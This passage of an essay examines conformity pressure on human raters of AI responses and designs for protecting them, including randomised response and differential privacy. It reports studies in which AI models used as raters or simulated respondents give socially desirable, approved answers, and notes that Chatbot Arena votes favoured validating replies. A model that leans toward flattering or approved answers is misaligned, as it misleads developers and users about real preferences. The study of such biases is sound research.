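Ten people can't represent thousands, and people who talk to journalists may be unhappier than their colleagues. The account of bullying comes from one worker, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. But the meetings are a good reason to expect some conformity, because they make disagreement slow and awkward. A rater who is tired of meetings can avoid the next one by guessing what a colleague will choose and choosing the same.

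GlobalLogic's raters submit an answer before they meet. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down an answer first resisted a wrong majority much better, so the ratings from before a meeting probably reflect what raters think better than the ones they agree on afterwards. A developer could ask its contractor for both sets of ratings and see how often the meetings change the result, and in which direction.

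Google may also have made its raters more dependent on one another. The *Guardian* cites a TechCrunch report that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater said he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". Raters this unsure would probably follow a colleague's judgement even if their own ratings were anonymous.

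Google told the *Guardian* that the ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, conformity at GlobalLogic would distort how Google evaluates its products more than how it trains them. That could still lead Google to release the worse version of a chatbot.

### Following guidelines or giving an opinion

A rater who picks the response that best fits the guidelines isn't necessarily falsifying a preference, because the rater wasn't asked for one. In April 2025, GlobalLogic's raters received new guidelines under which a model could repeat a user's hate speech without committing a safety violation, as long as the model had not produced it first. A rater who finds such a reply disgusting but marks it as acceptable is doing the job correctly. Anonymity would not make that rating reflect the rater's own opinion.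 If anything, anonymous raters might start to ignore the guidelines, and the developer would get a mixture of guideline-based ratings and personal opinions.

Some researchers ask raters for their own opinions. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Zero meant something like asking about the weather in Seattle, and 100 something like asking how to traffic children. The researchers told participants to rate everything else according to their own values. Ratings varied most for prompts of intermediate to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Conformity could distort ratings most on these prompts, because opinion on them is often closely divided.

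### A number in place of a name

Developers and researchers often receive ratings labelled with a number instead of a name. This protects raters from the people who analyse the data, but those are rarely the people raters worry about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements of toxic text, an outside vendor recruited and managed the raters, and the researchers received only pseudonymous ratings. This was a sensible way to keep details about the raters' identities from leaking, but the vendor that employed them could still see information about each one.

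Kirn Gill II, who rates Google products for the vendor Telus, told the union CWA that raters are treated as "little more than employee ID numbers". He was complaining about a lack of respect. The ID number doesn't make him anonymous to Telus, which presumably uses it to pay him.

Some projects have gone further and kept no way to link a person to an answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposed set of questions for documenting how people label data, includes an example of one such dataset. This meant nobody could later withdraw their answers, so the dataset's creators warned people beforehand and let them stop at any point. Strict anonymity like this suits a one-off project better than a permanent workforce whose mistakes an employer wants to correct.

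### Users, visitors and public consultations

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. When a logged-in user votes, the developer can link the vote to whatever it knows about the account's owner. The conversation is usually more revealing than the vote, and someone who has asked about their divorce may be identifiable from the text alone.

Even so, most users probably feel little pressure. Other users can't see their votes, and the developer can't fire them for rating a crude joke highly. They can also choose not to rate, just as X's users could scroll past a post they didn't want to endorse. The most likely exception is someone who uses a chatbot through an employer's account and may suspect that a manager can read the conversations.

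On public comparison sites, such as Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They can vote without giving a name, although a website can still record their network address. Nobody pays them or checks their work, so they have hardly any audience to please. Yet votes on Chatbot Arena often favoured responses that validated the user, so flattery can still influence people when the audience is removed. Removing the audience also makes cheating easier, because a supporter of one company who can recognise its model's style could vote for it repeatedly.

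Some researchers recruit anonymous volunteers. *NLPositionality* (2023), which examined whose views datasets and models reflect, collected ratings through LabintheWild, a site for online experiments. It advertised one task with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" That task had volunteers judge 25 situations, and another had them judge 15 possible examples of hate speech. The researchers stored the answers anonymously. People who respond to such an invitation are curious about AI, so their ratings may be frank but unrepresentative.

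Developers and governments can also ask the public directly, using software such as Polis. Participants write short statements, such as "A chatbot should refuse to give medical advice", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software groups people who voted alike. Participants usually can't see who wrote a statement, but an organiser can let them see how opinion is dividing during the vote. This leaves informational influence in place unless the organiser hides the results until the end.

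The table shows who can typically see each kind of rater. Arrangements vary from one company or project to another.

| Kind of rater | Fellow raters | Employer or recruiter | AI laboratory | Public | Audience that anonymity would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract worker | Yes, if they discuss cases | Yes | Often only a number | No | Employer, and colleagues if the discussions end |
| Paid study participant | No | Recruiting site knows the person | Often only a number | May see published answers without names | Recruiting site and researchers |
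| Chatbot user clicking a thumb | No | Possibly, on a work account | Yes, if logged in | No | Laboratory |
| Visitor to a comparison site | No | None | Perhaps a network address | May see totals | Almost none |
| Participant in a Polis exercise | See statements and perhaps totals | Yes, if a panel company recruited them | Depends on the organiser | May see statements and totals | Organiser and recruiter |

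Anonymity could therefore help contract workers most, but they are also the hardest raters to make anonymous, because their employer has to pay them and wants to know whether they are reading the responses.

### Scores for agreeing

Companies often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who had a high rate of agreement with one another (76%), while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% among theirs. Another team relied on a "super group" who agreed closely with experts.

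Checking whether raters agree makes sense when a question has a right answer. If nine raters say a summary leaves out a date and one says it doesn't, the one has probably misread it. But Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues that the idea that every item has one right label fails in subjective areas such as ethics. In those areas, an agreement score partly measures how common a rater's opinion is.

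Suppose a rater privately prefers response B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. The company compares each answer with that of one randomly chosen colleague. The rater will match 70% of the time by choosing A and 30% of the time by choosing B, whatever they think of the responses. If $q$ is the share expected to choose A, $m$ is what a match is worth to the rater, and $v$ is what answering honestly is worth, the rater answers honestly only if

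$$v > (2q - 1)\,m.$$

With $q$ at 70% and a match worth 5 cents, a rater who prefers B will choose it only if honesty is worth more than 2 cents to them. The rater would have the same reason to choose A even if the company paid the bonus through a machine that deleted their identity a second later.

Checking each answer against more colleagues makes this worse. If the company compares answers with the majority of five colleagues, a rater who chooses A will match about 84% of the time, and with nine colleagues about 90%. An honest B then costs the rater about 3.4 cents with five colleagues and 4 cents with nine, up from 2 cents. A company that enlarges its panels to make the consensus more reliable would also raise the reward for guessing it.

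The guess can even become true because raters act on it. Imagine 100 raters, 60 of whom prefer B. All of them expect 70% to choose A, and each earns 5 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague, so they expect A to earn them 2 cents more on average than B. Suppose B's supporters value honesty at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 4 cents. The half who value it at less than 2 cents switch, giving A 40 sincere votes and 30 insincere ones. This matches the 70% everyone expected, so no one has reason to suspect that most of the group prefers B. If they had all expected 80%, A would have received 85%.

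Public accounts don't show that AI companies commonly pay raters a bonus for each match with a colleague, but a minimum score can have the same effect. Suppose a fifth of a rater's tasks are contentious, and only 30% of colleagues share the rater's view on these. On the other tasks, the rater matches colleagues 85% of the time. The rater scores 74% overall by answering honestly and 82% by going along with the majority on the contentious tasks. If the company drops everyone below 75%, an attentive rater who answers honestly loses the job. The company can do this without knowing the rater's name, as long as it links each score to an ID number.

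Hiring can skew ratings before any rater feels pressure to conform. If 60 of 100 applicants prefer behaviour B and 40 prefer behaviour A, and a hiring test based on agreement with experts keeps 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, the company hires 24 supporters of B and 32 of A. B's share falls from 60% to 43%, even if every rater is sincere. Anonymity would not correct this, because the missing opinions belong to people the company didn't hire.

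Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that checks based on agreement can't remove a bias that raters share, because raters who all lean the same way agree closely. A developer can avoid most of these problems by scoring raters only on test comparisons with a clear right answer, and telling them that disagreeing on contentious comparisons won't count against them.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

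A company can also check whether a rater is consistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, Li and colleagues' set of harm ratings. They compared the scores each person gave to very similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

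Both figures probably overstate the problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues then required identical prompts and responses in PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs were left. Many of the others may have got different scores because the chatbot replied differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved meaningfully different prompts, which a careful person might well have rated differently.

The better evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

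Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether inconsistent raters change the majority verdict. They scored each person on how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, compared with across randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters, took the majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm, and compared the results for different pools of raters.

| Pool that the five raters came from | Prompts whose majority label changed, compared with drawing from everyone | Share of the 150 prompts |
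|---|---|---|
| The more consistent half | 17 | 11.3% |
| The less consistent half | 11 | 7.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters affected 18.6% of prompts, and its conclusion gives the figure as nearly one in five. But the appendix lists only 17 affected prompts, or 11.3%, for that filter. Adding the 11 prompts that changed when only the inconsistent raters were kept gives 18.7%, so the abstract's figure may combine the results of two opposite filters. The 11.3% figure seems safer.

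Even 11% is probably more than a developer would see in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, aiming for 64% in the middle three of eleven harm levels. Raters are often almost evenly split on these, so small changes in the group of raters can flip the result.

The consistent half also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. But their measure can make a careful rater look inconsistent, because Li and colleagues wrote prompts on the same subject at different levels of harm. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm varies little within that theme, while one who rates a researcher's question as less harmful than a dangerous request varies a lot. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore exist because some raters judge by topic and others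 by detail.

The study didn't vary who could see the ratings, so it can't show how much raters conformed or what anonymity would do. Consistency is also a poor test for conformity, because a rater who always gives the respectable answer will give it again next month. If 60 of 100 raters answer sincerely and 40 give the approved answer, a consistency filter that removes half of the sincere raters but only a quarter of the others raises the conformists' share from 40% to 50%. A developer who wants honest ratings shouldn't rely on such a filter without first addressing who can see the ratings.

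### An audit that has not begun

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed a framework about raters' working conditions in July 2026 and revised it that September. They suspect that raters who spend months reading about violence, abuse and self-harm come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Raters on the same project would shift toward the same preference, and the model would learn it.

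This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing part of it. The work so far consists of the algebra of how such a bias could pass into a model, five predictions, and measures of comforting language, such as how soon a reply validates the user's feelings and how often it then redirects them towards help. It includes no ratings or measurements of raters. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comfort grows with the time they have spent on distressing content, and only companies hold the records needed to check it.

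The planned pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of its training. Each would answer 200 prompts five times, for a total of 3,000 responses. Some prompts concern grief or loneliness, and others are plain requests for information. The pilot would show whether the measures are reliable and whether they detect differences between types of prompt and stages of training. It couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's preference training, so a change at that stage might have little to do with human raters.

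Their approach could still help with conformity. They suggest looking for sudden shifts in ratings when working conditions change for everyone at once, such as after new guidelines or a new vendor policy. If a vendor switched to anonymous ratings on a known date, a developer could check whether ratings shifted that week on contentious pairs but not on uncontentious ones. This would be weaker than a randomised test, since vendors often change several things together, but it would need no new ratings.

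### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge responses, as they did for Tulu 3, and researchers use them as simulated survey respondents. A model has no job to lose and no colleagues to face, but it can still reproduce approved opinions when no one is watching. This is because it learns from what people have said, and developers then train it to avoid offensive answers.

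Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared simulated survey respondents with real ones. They used ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, on topics such as refugees, gay marriage and gun laws. They gave a model a short description of each of 5,441 simulated people, including race, age, party and church attendance, and asked how that person would answer. They had also labelled the socially desirable answer to nine of the questions.

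On average, all three models leaned towards the desirable answers more than the real respondents did. Chapala and colleagues measure this with a gap from −1 to 1. On a question with unordered options, a gap of 0.2 means that the simulated respondents chose the desirable answer 20 percentage points more often than real people did. The average gap was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The larger Llama's average makes it look more accurate than it was, because some of its answers leaned the other way. For example, it chose "favour" on gay marriage less often than people did.

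One remedy was to give the models the reassurance that researchers give human respondents. The prompt said that no answer was correct or desirable, that nobody would evaluate or judge the responses, and that sincerity would help. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average size of the gap grew from about 0.20 to 0.26 (95% confidence interval for the increase: 0.02 to 0.12). The other two models showed no clear change. Asking how "this respondent" would answer, instead of asking the model directly, reduced the gap for GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama.

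This is what we would expect if the model's approved answers don't come from fear. A promise of privacy helps a person by reducing the risk of answering honestly, but for a model it is only more text. It may even resemble text that comes before careful, polite answers.

Chapala and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of social approval from that of politics, because the socially desirable answer to all nine questions was also the more left-leaning one. The models may have reproduced a political slant rather than a bias toward socially desirable answers. Newer models may also behave differently from those tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. But the survey's human respondents may themselves have given more socially desirable answers than they believed, in which case the models were even further from what people privately think.

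AI raters can also reproduce conformity among earlier human raters. Suppose a developer trains an AI judge on the ratings in which B got only 40% of the votes, although 60% of raters preferred it. If the judge always picks the response that most raters would have voted for, it picks A every time, which exaggerates the distortion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that when AI models do the judging, a bias may pass from one model to the next with no human rater involved. Making human raters anonymous would then help only if the developer also retrained the judge on their new ratings.

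### An experiment that seems to be missing

The clearest test of how anonymity affects AI ratings would be to give the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one identifiable and one anonymous. No such study seems to have been published, though AI companies may have run one privately. In their studies, Treiman, Ho and Kool varied whether people thought they were training an AI, but not whether anyone could identify them.

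The nearest published trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), tested the effects of hiding conference peer reviewers' names from one another while they discuss a paper. This is similar to hiding raters' identities from their colleagues in a consensus meeting. Afterwards, 159 reviewers and senior reviewers rated their preference on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer names shown) to 2 (strongly prefer names hidden). The average was 0.35, a weak preference for hiding names.

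The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.36 to 3.08 for this average, which can't be right because the scale stops at 2. That range seems to describe the spread of individual answers. With a standard deviation of 1.38 and 159 answers, the interval for the average is about 0.14 to 0.56, so the preference is small but probably real among those who replied. The answers show what reviewers would like, not whether they judged papers differently.

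An experiment on AI raters would not be expensive. A company would need about 100 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one at Berkeley, from 50% to 70% on one pair of responses. For a 5-point shift it would need nearly 1,600 in each. A vendor with 1,500 raters could detect a shift of about 7 points on a single pair, and smaller ones by averaging over many pairs. The experiment would have to drop agreement scores for both groups, or the anonymous raters would still have a reason to guess what others would choose.

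## Can ratings be protected without relying on a promise?

Raters who are promised anonymity have to trust the company, because they can't see what it stores. Randomised response removes most of the need for trust. Raters let chance decide whether they report their real preference or the opposite, so anyone who reads an answer, even beside the rater's name, can't be sure what the rater thought. The company can still calculate how the whole group voted, but it needs about four times as many ratings to be as precise. Other designs need fewer ratings, but most of them depend on a promise, and several make careless or biased raters harder to find.

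### Letting chance answer

In 1965, Warner, in *Randomized Response*, suggested that people would cooperate more with surveys if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. Suppose a university wants to know how many of its students have cheated in an exam. A version of his method would work like this:

1. The interviewer gives a student a spinner with a 75% chance of stopping on "I have cheated" and a 25% chance of stopping on "I have never cheated".
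2. The student spins it where the interviewer can't see.
3. The student says whether the statement is true, without saying which statement it was.

A "yes" could come from a cheat whose spinner stopped on "I have cheated" or from an honest student whose spinner stopped on "I have never cheated".

Suppose 300 of 1,000 students have cheated. On average, 225 of them get "I have cheated" and say yes. Of the 700 honest students, 175 get "I have never cheated" and also say yes. The university therefore hears yes from 400 students, or 40%. If $p$ is the chance of getting the sensitive statement and $\pi$ is the true share of cheats, the share who say yes is

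$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}.$$

Here the estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, which gives the true figure of 30%.

Each answer still reveals something. Before the interview, the university could only put a given student's chance of being a cheat at 30%. That chance rises to 56% (225 out of 400) after a yes and falls to 12.5% after a no. Setting $p$ closer to 50% protects students better, but at exactly 50% the answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

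The protection also makes the estimate less precise. With $n$ people, its variance is $\lambda(1-\lambda)/\big(n(2p-1)^2\big)$, or $0.96/n$ in this example. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a variance of $0.21/n$, so the university needs about 4.6 times as many students for the same precision. In Warner's own example, where half the population belongs to the sensitive group, a standard error of 5 points takes about 400 people instead of 100.

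Whether randomised response is worth using depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner considered a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to a group and one in ten of its members deny it. The average squared error of randomised response is 0.4 times that of the direct question if $p$ is 0.7, but 1.62 times if $p$ is 0.6. With 2,000 people, randomised response does better even at 0.6, because a larger sample reduces the noise from the spinner but not the error from the lies. These comparisons assume that everyone tells the truth when using the spinner.

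### Do people tell the truth with a spinner?

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined 38 studies. In six of them, the researchers already knew that every participant had the sensitive characteristic, so every denial was false. Randomised response modestly reduced false answers, which averaged 38%, compared with 49% for other methods.

The results also varied a lot. In one study, the share of wrong answers was 11% with randomised response and 25% in face-to-face interviews. In another, it was 20% with randomised response and 32% to 35% with interviews and questionnaires. But in two of the five studies that made a comparison, randomised response produced more wrong answers than face-to-face interviews: 43% compared with 40% in one, and 28% compared with 16% in the other.

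The other 32 studies had no records to check against, so their researchers took a higher estimate as a truer one. By that measure, randomised response did better the more sensitive the topic was. But the procedure adds steps that people can misunderstand or cheat on, and confusion can look like honesty. If a share $c$ of people ignore the spinner and answer at random, Warner's formula gives

$$(1-c)\pi + \frac{c}{2}.$$

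If one person in ten does this, a survey about something nobody has ever done will find that 5% have done it.

Confusion can't explain the best results in the studies with known answers. People who answered at random under Warner's method would appear to be wrong 50% of the time, so random answers can't have reduced the error rate to 11% or 20%. Confusion might have contributed in a study where the error rate fell from 75–81% to 51–54%, although that study used other versions of the method, for which random answers would give a different rate.

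### Two statements at once

The crosswise model needs no spinner. The researcher pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency is known, such as "I have cheated in an exam" and "My mother was born in January, February or March". People answer either "exactly one is true" or "both or neither are true". If 30% have cheated and a quarter of mothers were born in those months, 40% will say "exactly one", and the calculation is the same as for a spinner with $p$ at 75%. Neither answer looks more innocent than the other, so a nervous person has no obvious safe choice.

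In *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the crosswise model works better than direct questions. It generally produced higher estimates, and the difference grew with the sensitivity of the topic. However, researchers in 39 of the studies assumed that higher estimates were better, and only eight studies assessed what happened when people didn't follow the instructions.

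The link with sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sagoe and colleagues treated a topic as more sensitive the further the direct answers were from 50%. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, so they would raise an estimate of 2% a lot and leave an estimate of 50% unchanged. Careless answers alone could therefore produce the link. Sagoe and colleagues may still be right that the model makes people more honest, but their review can't show how much of the increase was due to honesty.

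Companies would need to choose the harmless statement carefully. Many studies use birthdays, but an employer usually knows its raters' own birthdays and could work out their answers. A statement about the birthday of the rater's mother would be safer, but not if it accompanied every comparison. An employer who learned a rater's true opinion on one pair could work out whether the statement was true and then decode all of that rater's other answers. Each comparison would therefore need its own harmless statement, which would soon become tedious.

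### Flipping a preference

Randomised response is simpler for preference comparisons. The rater chooses between A and B, and the choice has a 25% chance of being reversed before anyone records it.

This provides a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A method satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. For a choice between two options, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of keeping the true answer as

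$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

Keeping the rater's choice 75% of the time and reversing it otherwise corresponds to $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A record of B is three times as likely if the rater prefers B as it is if the rater prefers A, so reading the record can multiply the odds by three at most. If a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that a rater prefers a cruel joke, a record showing that the rater chose it should raise this only to 25%. This limit holds whatever else the supervisor knows, unless they know how the chance event turned out.

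Suppose that 1,000 raters all report their preferences honestly and 60% of them prefer B. After the flips, about 55% of the recorded choices are for B, and the formula converts this back to 60%. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the flips, but B still clearly wins. Under conformity pressure, only 40% of the same group chose B, so the noisier estimate is much closer to the truth.

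A closer result would need far more raters. If B's true share were 52%, a developer would need about 2,400 raters without flipping, and about 9,600 with flipping, to distinguish it from a tie.

### Who does the flipping?

Raters could toss two coins for each pair and mark the response they like less whenever both land heads. They wouldn't have to trust the company, because even if it recorded their names and kept every answer, it couldn't be sure which response any of them preferred on a particular pair, as long as nobody saw the coins.

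Some raters might refuse to mark an answer they find shameful, even when the coins tell them to. Suppose one rater in ten always marks A because B is the cruder response, and these raters are equally common among those who prefer A and those who prefer B. B's recorded share falls from 55% to 49.5%. The formula turns this into an estimate of 49%, so B loses. B would still have won an ordinary count, with 54%, if the same raters had always marked A. The formula doubles every shift in the recorded share, including shifts caused by raters who break the rules.

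Software could flip the choices instead, so that no rater has to mark a response they dislike. But raters would then have to trust that the software does this and deletes the original choices. This would be much easier to check if the software ran on the rater's own device and outsiders could inspect its code. Raters would still need some trust, but less than if they relied on a company's word.

### Privacy from whom?

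Most recent work on private preference training protects raters from somebody other than their employer. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that choices on political or ethical prompts can reveal a person's beliefs and expose them to harassment or discrimination at work. Their method adds randomness while the developer trains the language model, to hide which of two responses each person preferred. Because the developer still starts with the true preferences, the method protects raters from people who study the trained model but not from a supervisor with access to the original data.

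Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise when they train the reward model. They protect the prompt and responses as well as the choice, because the text can identify someone. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. Flipping that user's thumbs-up would hide very little. For a paid rater who judges prompts written by others, protecting the choice is usually enough.

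*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) is about replacing real preferences with synthetic ones. Developers could share the synthetic data more safely, but someone still has to collect the real data first.

Protecting privacy requires far fewer extra ratings if raters trust the collector with their true answers. In Cho and Sun's theory, the extra error caused by privacy shrinks with the square of the number of records, while ordinary sampling error shrinks only in proportion to that number. With enough data, privacy adds almost no error. If raters flip their own answers instead, the company needs about four times as many ratings for the same accuracy, however many it collects. But methods that depend on trusting the collector do little for raters who worry about the collector.

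### The cost to the trained model

If a developer trains on flipped labels without correcting for the flips, the model learns weaker preferences. In the example with 60% support, B's lead over A in fitted score falls from 0.41 to 0.20. Jiang and colleagues object to random flipping because it biases training in this way.

A developer who knows how often the labels flip can remove that bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. If $f$ is the flip rate, $L$ is the loss on the recorded choice and $L'$ is the loss on the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

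$$\frac{(1-f)L - fL'}{1-2f}.$$

With $f$ at 25%, this is $1.5L - 0.5L'$. The divisor is the same as Warner's, because $1-2f$ equals $2p-1$ when $p = 1-f$. As in his surveys, the correction removes the bias but leaves the extra noise.

That noise comes on top of ordinary mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If that means wrong labels, a further 25% chance of a flip would raise the share of wrong labels to 35–45%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Every training method got worse as the flips increased, though some much less than others.

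Wang and colleagues offer their own correction for noisy preferences, which doesn't require the exact error rate. But it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, while conformity pushes ratings in one direction. If conformity has reduced B's share from 60% to 40%, a correction for 20% random errors would give (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 33%, which is even further from the truth. A developer should therefore use this arithmetic to correct for the flips it introduced on purpose, but not for social pressure.

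In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) measured how much differential privacy reduces the match between a model's answers to multiple-choice opinion questions and the distribution of people's answers. They scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Similarity to people's answers | Chance that a label changes, with four options |
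|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | – |
| Original answers | 0.843 | 0% |
| Randomised response, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.748 | 52% |
| Randomised response, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 0.836 | 2% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, training produced about two-fifths of the improvement it produced with the original answers. At $\varepsilon = 5$, it produced nearly all of it, but the guarantee allows an answer to change the odds by a factor of 148. That is hardly any protection. Choices between two responses should be affected less, since only 27% of them would flip at $\varepsilon = 1$.

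Cho and Sun tested their private reward model on 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It agreed with the human choice 58.9% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$, compared with 52% to 53% for two other private methods. Guessing would score 50%. The comparison is loose because Cho and Sun scored the other methods by a different measure. They also didn't include a model trained without privacy. They suspect their reward model was too simple to do much better, so privacy could reduce accuracy less than these low scores suggest.

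### Raters who judge hundreds of pairs

Randomised response protects a single answer well, but it protects a rater's general opinions poorly if the company can link all their answers. Suppose a rater judges 200 pairs in which one response is blunt and the other gentle. Even with a quarter of the choices flipped, the company can estimate how often the rater prefers the blunt response with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It could easily tell a rater who prefers bluntness 80% of the time from one who prefers it 40% of the time.

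*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult it is to protect everything one person contributes. If a rater gives 50 answers and the whole set must satisfy $\varepsilon = 3$, each answer gets only a fiftieth of the privacy budget. Randomization then keeps the true answer just 51.5% of the time, and the company would need more than a thousand times as many ratings as it would without this protection.

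Zhang and colleagues' own method groups each rater's answers and adds noise during training. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 people. At $\varepsilon = 3$, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 39% of the time, so training had made the model worse. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the figure was 63%, but $e^8$ is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The method also requires the company to know which answers came from the same person.

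If a developer stores each flipped choice without a worker number, a supervisor can't analyse any one worker's pattern of choices. The flip should also happen only once. Jiang and colleagues explain that the possible leakage adds up each time a developer processes the same true preference with fresh randomness, but that processing an already private result adds none. A developer can therefore reuse a flipped label freely if nobody has kept the original.

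### Cheaper designs and what they lose

Companies have simpler options than randomised response, and can combine them.

| Design | What it prevents | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all ratings before showing any | Copying colleagues | Very little, if raters can discuss cases afterwards |
| Delete worker identifiers | Looking up a person's ratings | Removing a careless rater's past work, finding biased raters, comparing groups |
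| Report results only for large groups | Working out one person's choice from a small team's total | Studying small groups or checking a single team |
| Let raters privately change a rating until a deadline | Proving a rating to a boss or briber | Settling disputes about what a rater chose |
| Reveal names only when enough raters agree | Exposing lone dissenters | Investigating lone dissenters |

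Collecting ratings first takes almost no extra work, and the company keeps every record it needs for an audit. But it only protects raters from one another, because the company can still see who chose what.

Deleting worker identifiers gives raters more protection from their employer, but only if the company deletes them from every copy. It also lets one person vote repeatedly, as on a public comparison site. Cryptographers have a partial solution called a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The company signs a token for each task without seeing the token's serial number, and the rater later submits the token with a rating. The company can check that it signed the token and that nobody has used it before, but it can't tell who received it. Each rater can submit only as many ratings as they have tokens. If a rater turns out to be careless, though,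 the company can't find and remove the rest of their work.

Careless raters are also harder to catch when some answers are flipped at random. Suppose a company includes 20 test comparisons with obvious answers and requires 13 correct. If a quarter of answers are flipped, about 10% of careful raters would fail and about 13% of people clicking at random would pass. If software does the flipping, it can leave the test answers unchanged, because nobody needs protection for saying which of two sums is correct.

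Reporting only on large groups protects raters from readers of the report, but the collector still has each person's ratings. Readers can also subtract one total from another, so if two large groups differ by only a few people, the totals can expose how those few rated. This can happen when a dashboard shows a running total.

Researchers can still study group differences under randomised response by using an adapted form of regression, as Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues note. But when groups are small, they can reliably detect only large differences. With 50 raters in each of two groups and opinion about evenly split, a difference has to reach about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a quarter of the answers are flipped, it has to reach about 39. The company may care most about these small groups, such as raters from a minority that a joke is about.

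A rating system meets Stein Rokkan's second condition for a secret ballot if raters can't prove what they chose. If raters can quietly change a rating until a deadline, a screenshot doesn't prove their final rating to a team leader, or to a rival company that has offered money for favourable ratings. Software flipping alone doesn't help with bribery, because the briber can pay for a screenshot of the original click, and the developer's correction restores that click's average effect on the result. A system that allows changes needs to match a rater to an earlier rating, perhaps with the same blind-signed token, and it fails if a team leader takes the token and submits the rating personally.

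Threshold disclosure worked fairly well for the students at Berkeley, but it suits AI ratings less well because people outside the company don't usually need to know which rater chose which response. It could be more useful for complaints about the rating guidelines, which few raters would want to sign alone.

Auditing for bias is the hardest thing to reconcile with privacy. A company that can detect that a rater always favours one firm's chatbot can use the same records to detect that a rater always favours blunt answers about immigration. One compromise is to link a rater's answers only on uncontroversial subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. A rater who was secretly helping one chatbot would probably do so there too, and raters' political views would stay out of the linked records. The audit would still miss a rater whose bias appears only on political questions, and no system can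 catch that person without also recording everyone else's opinions.

### Pressures that none of these designs touch

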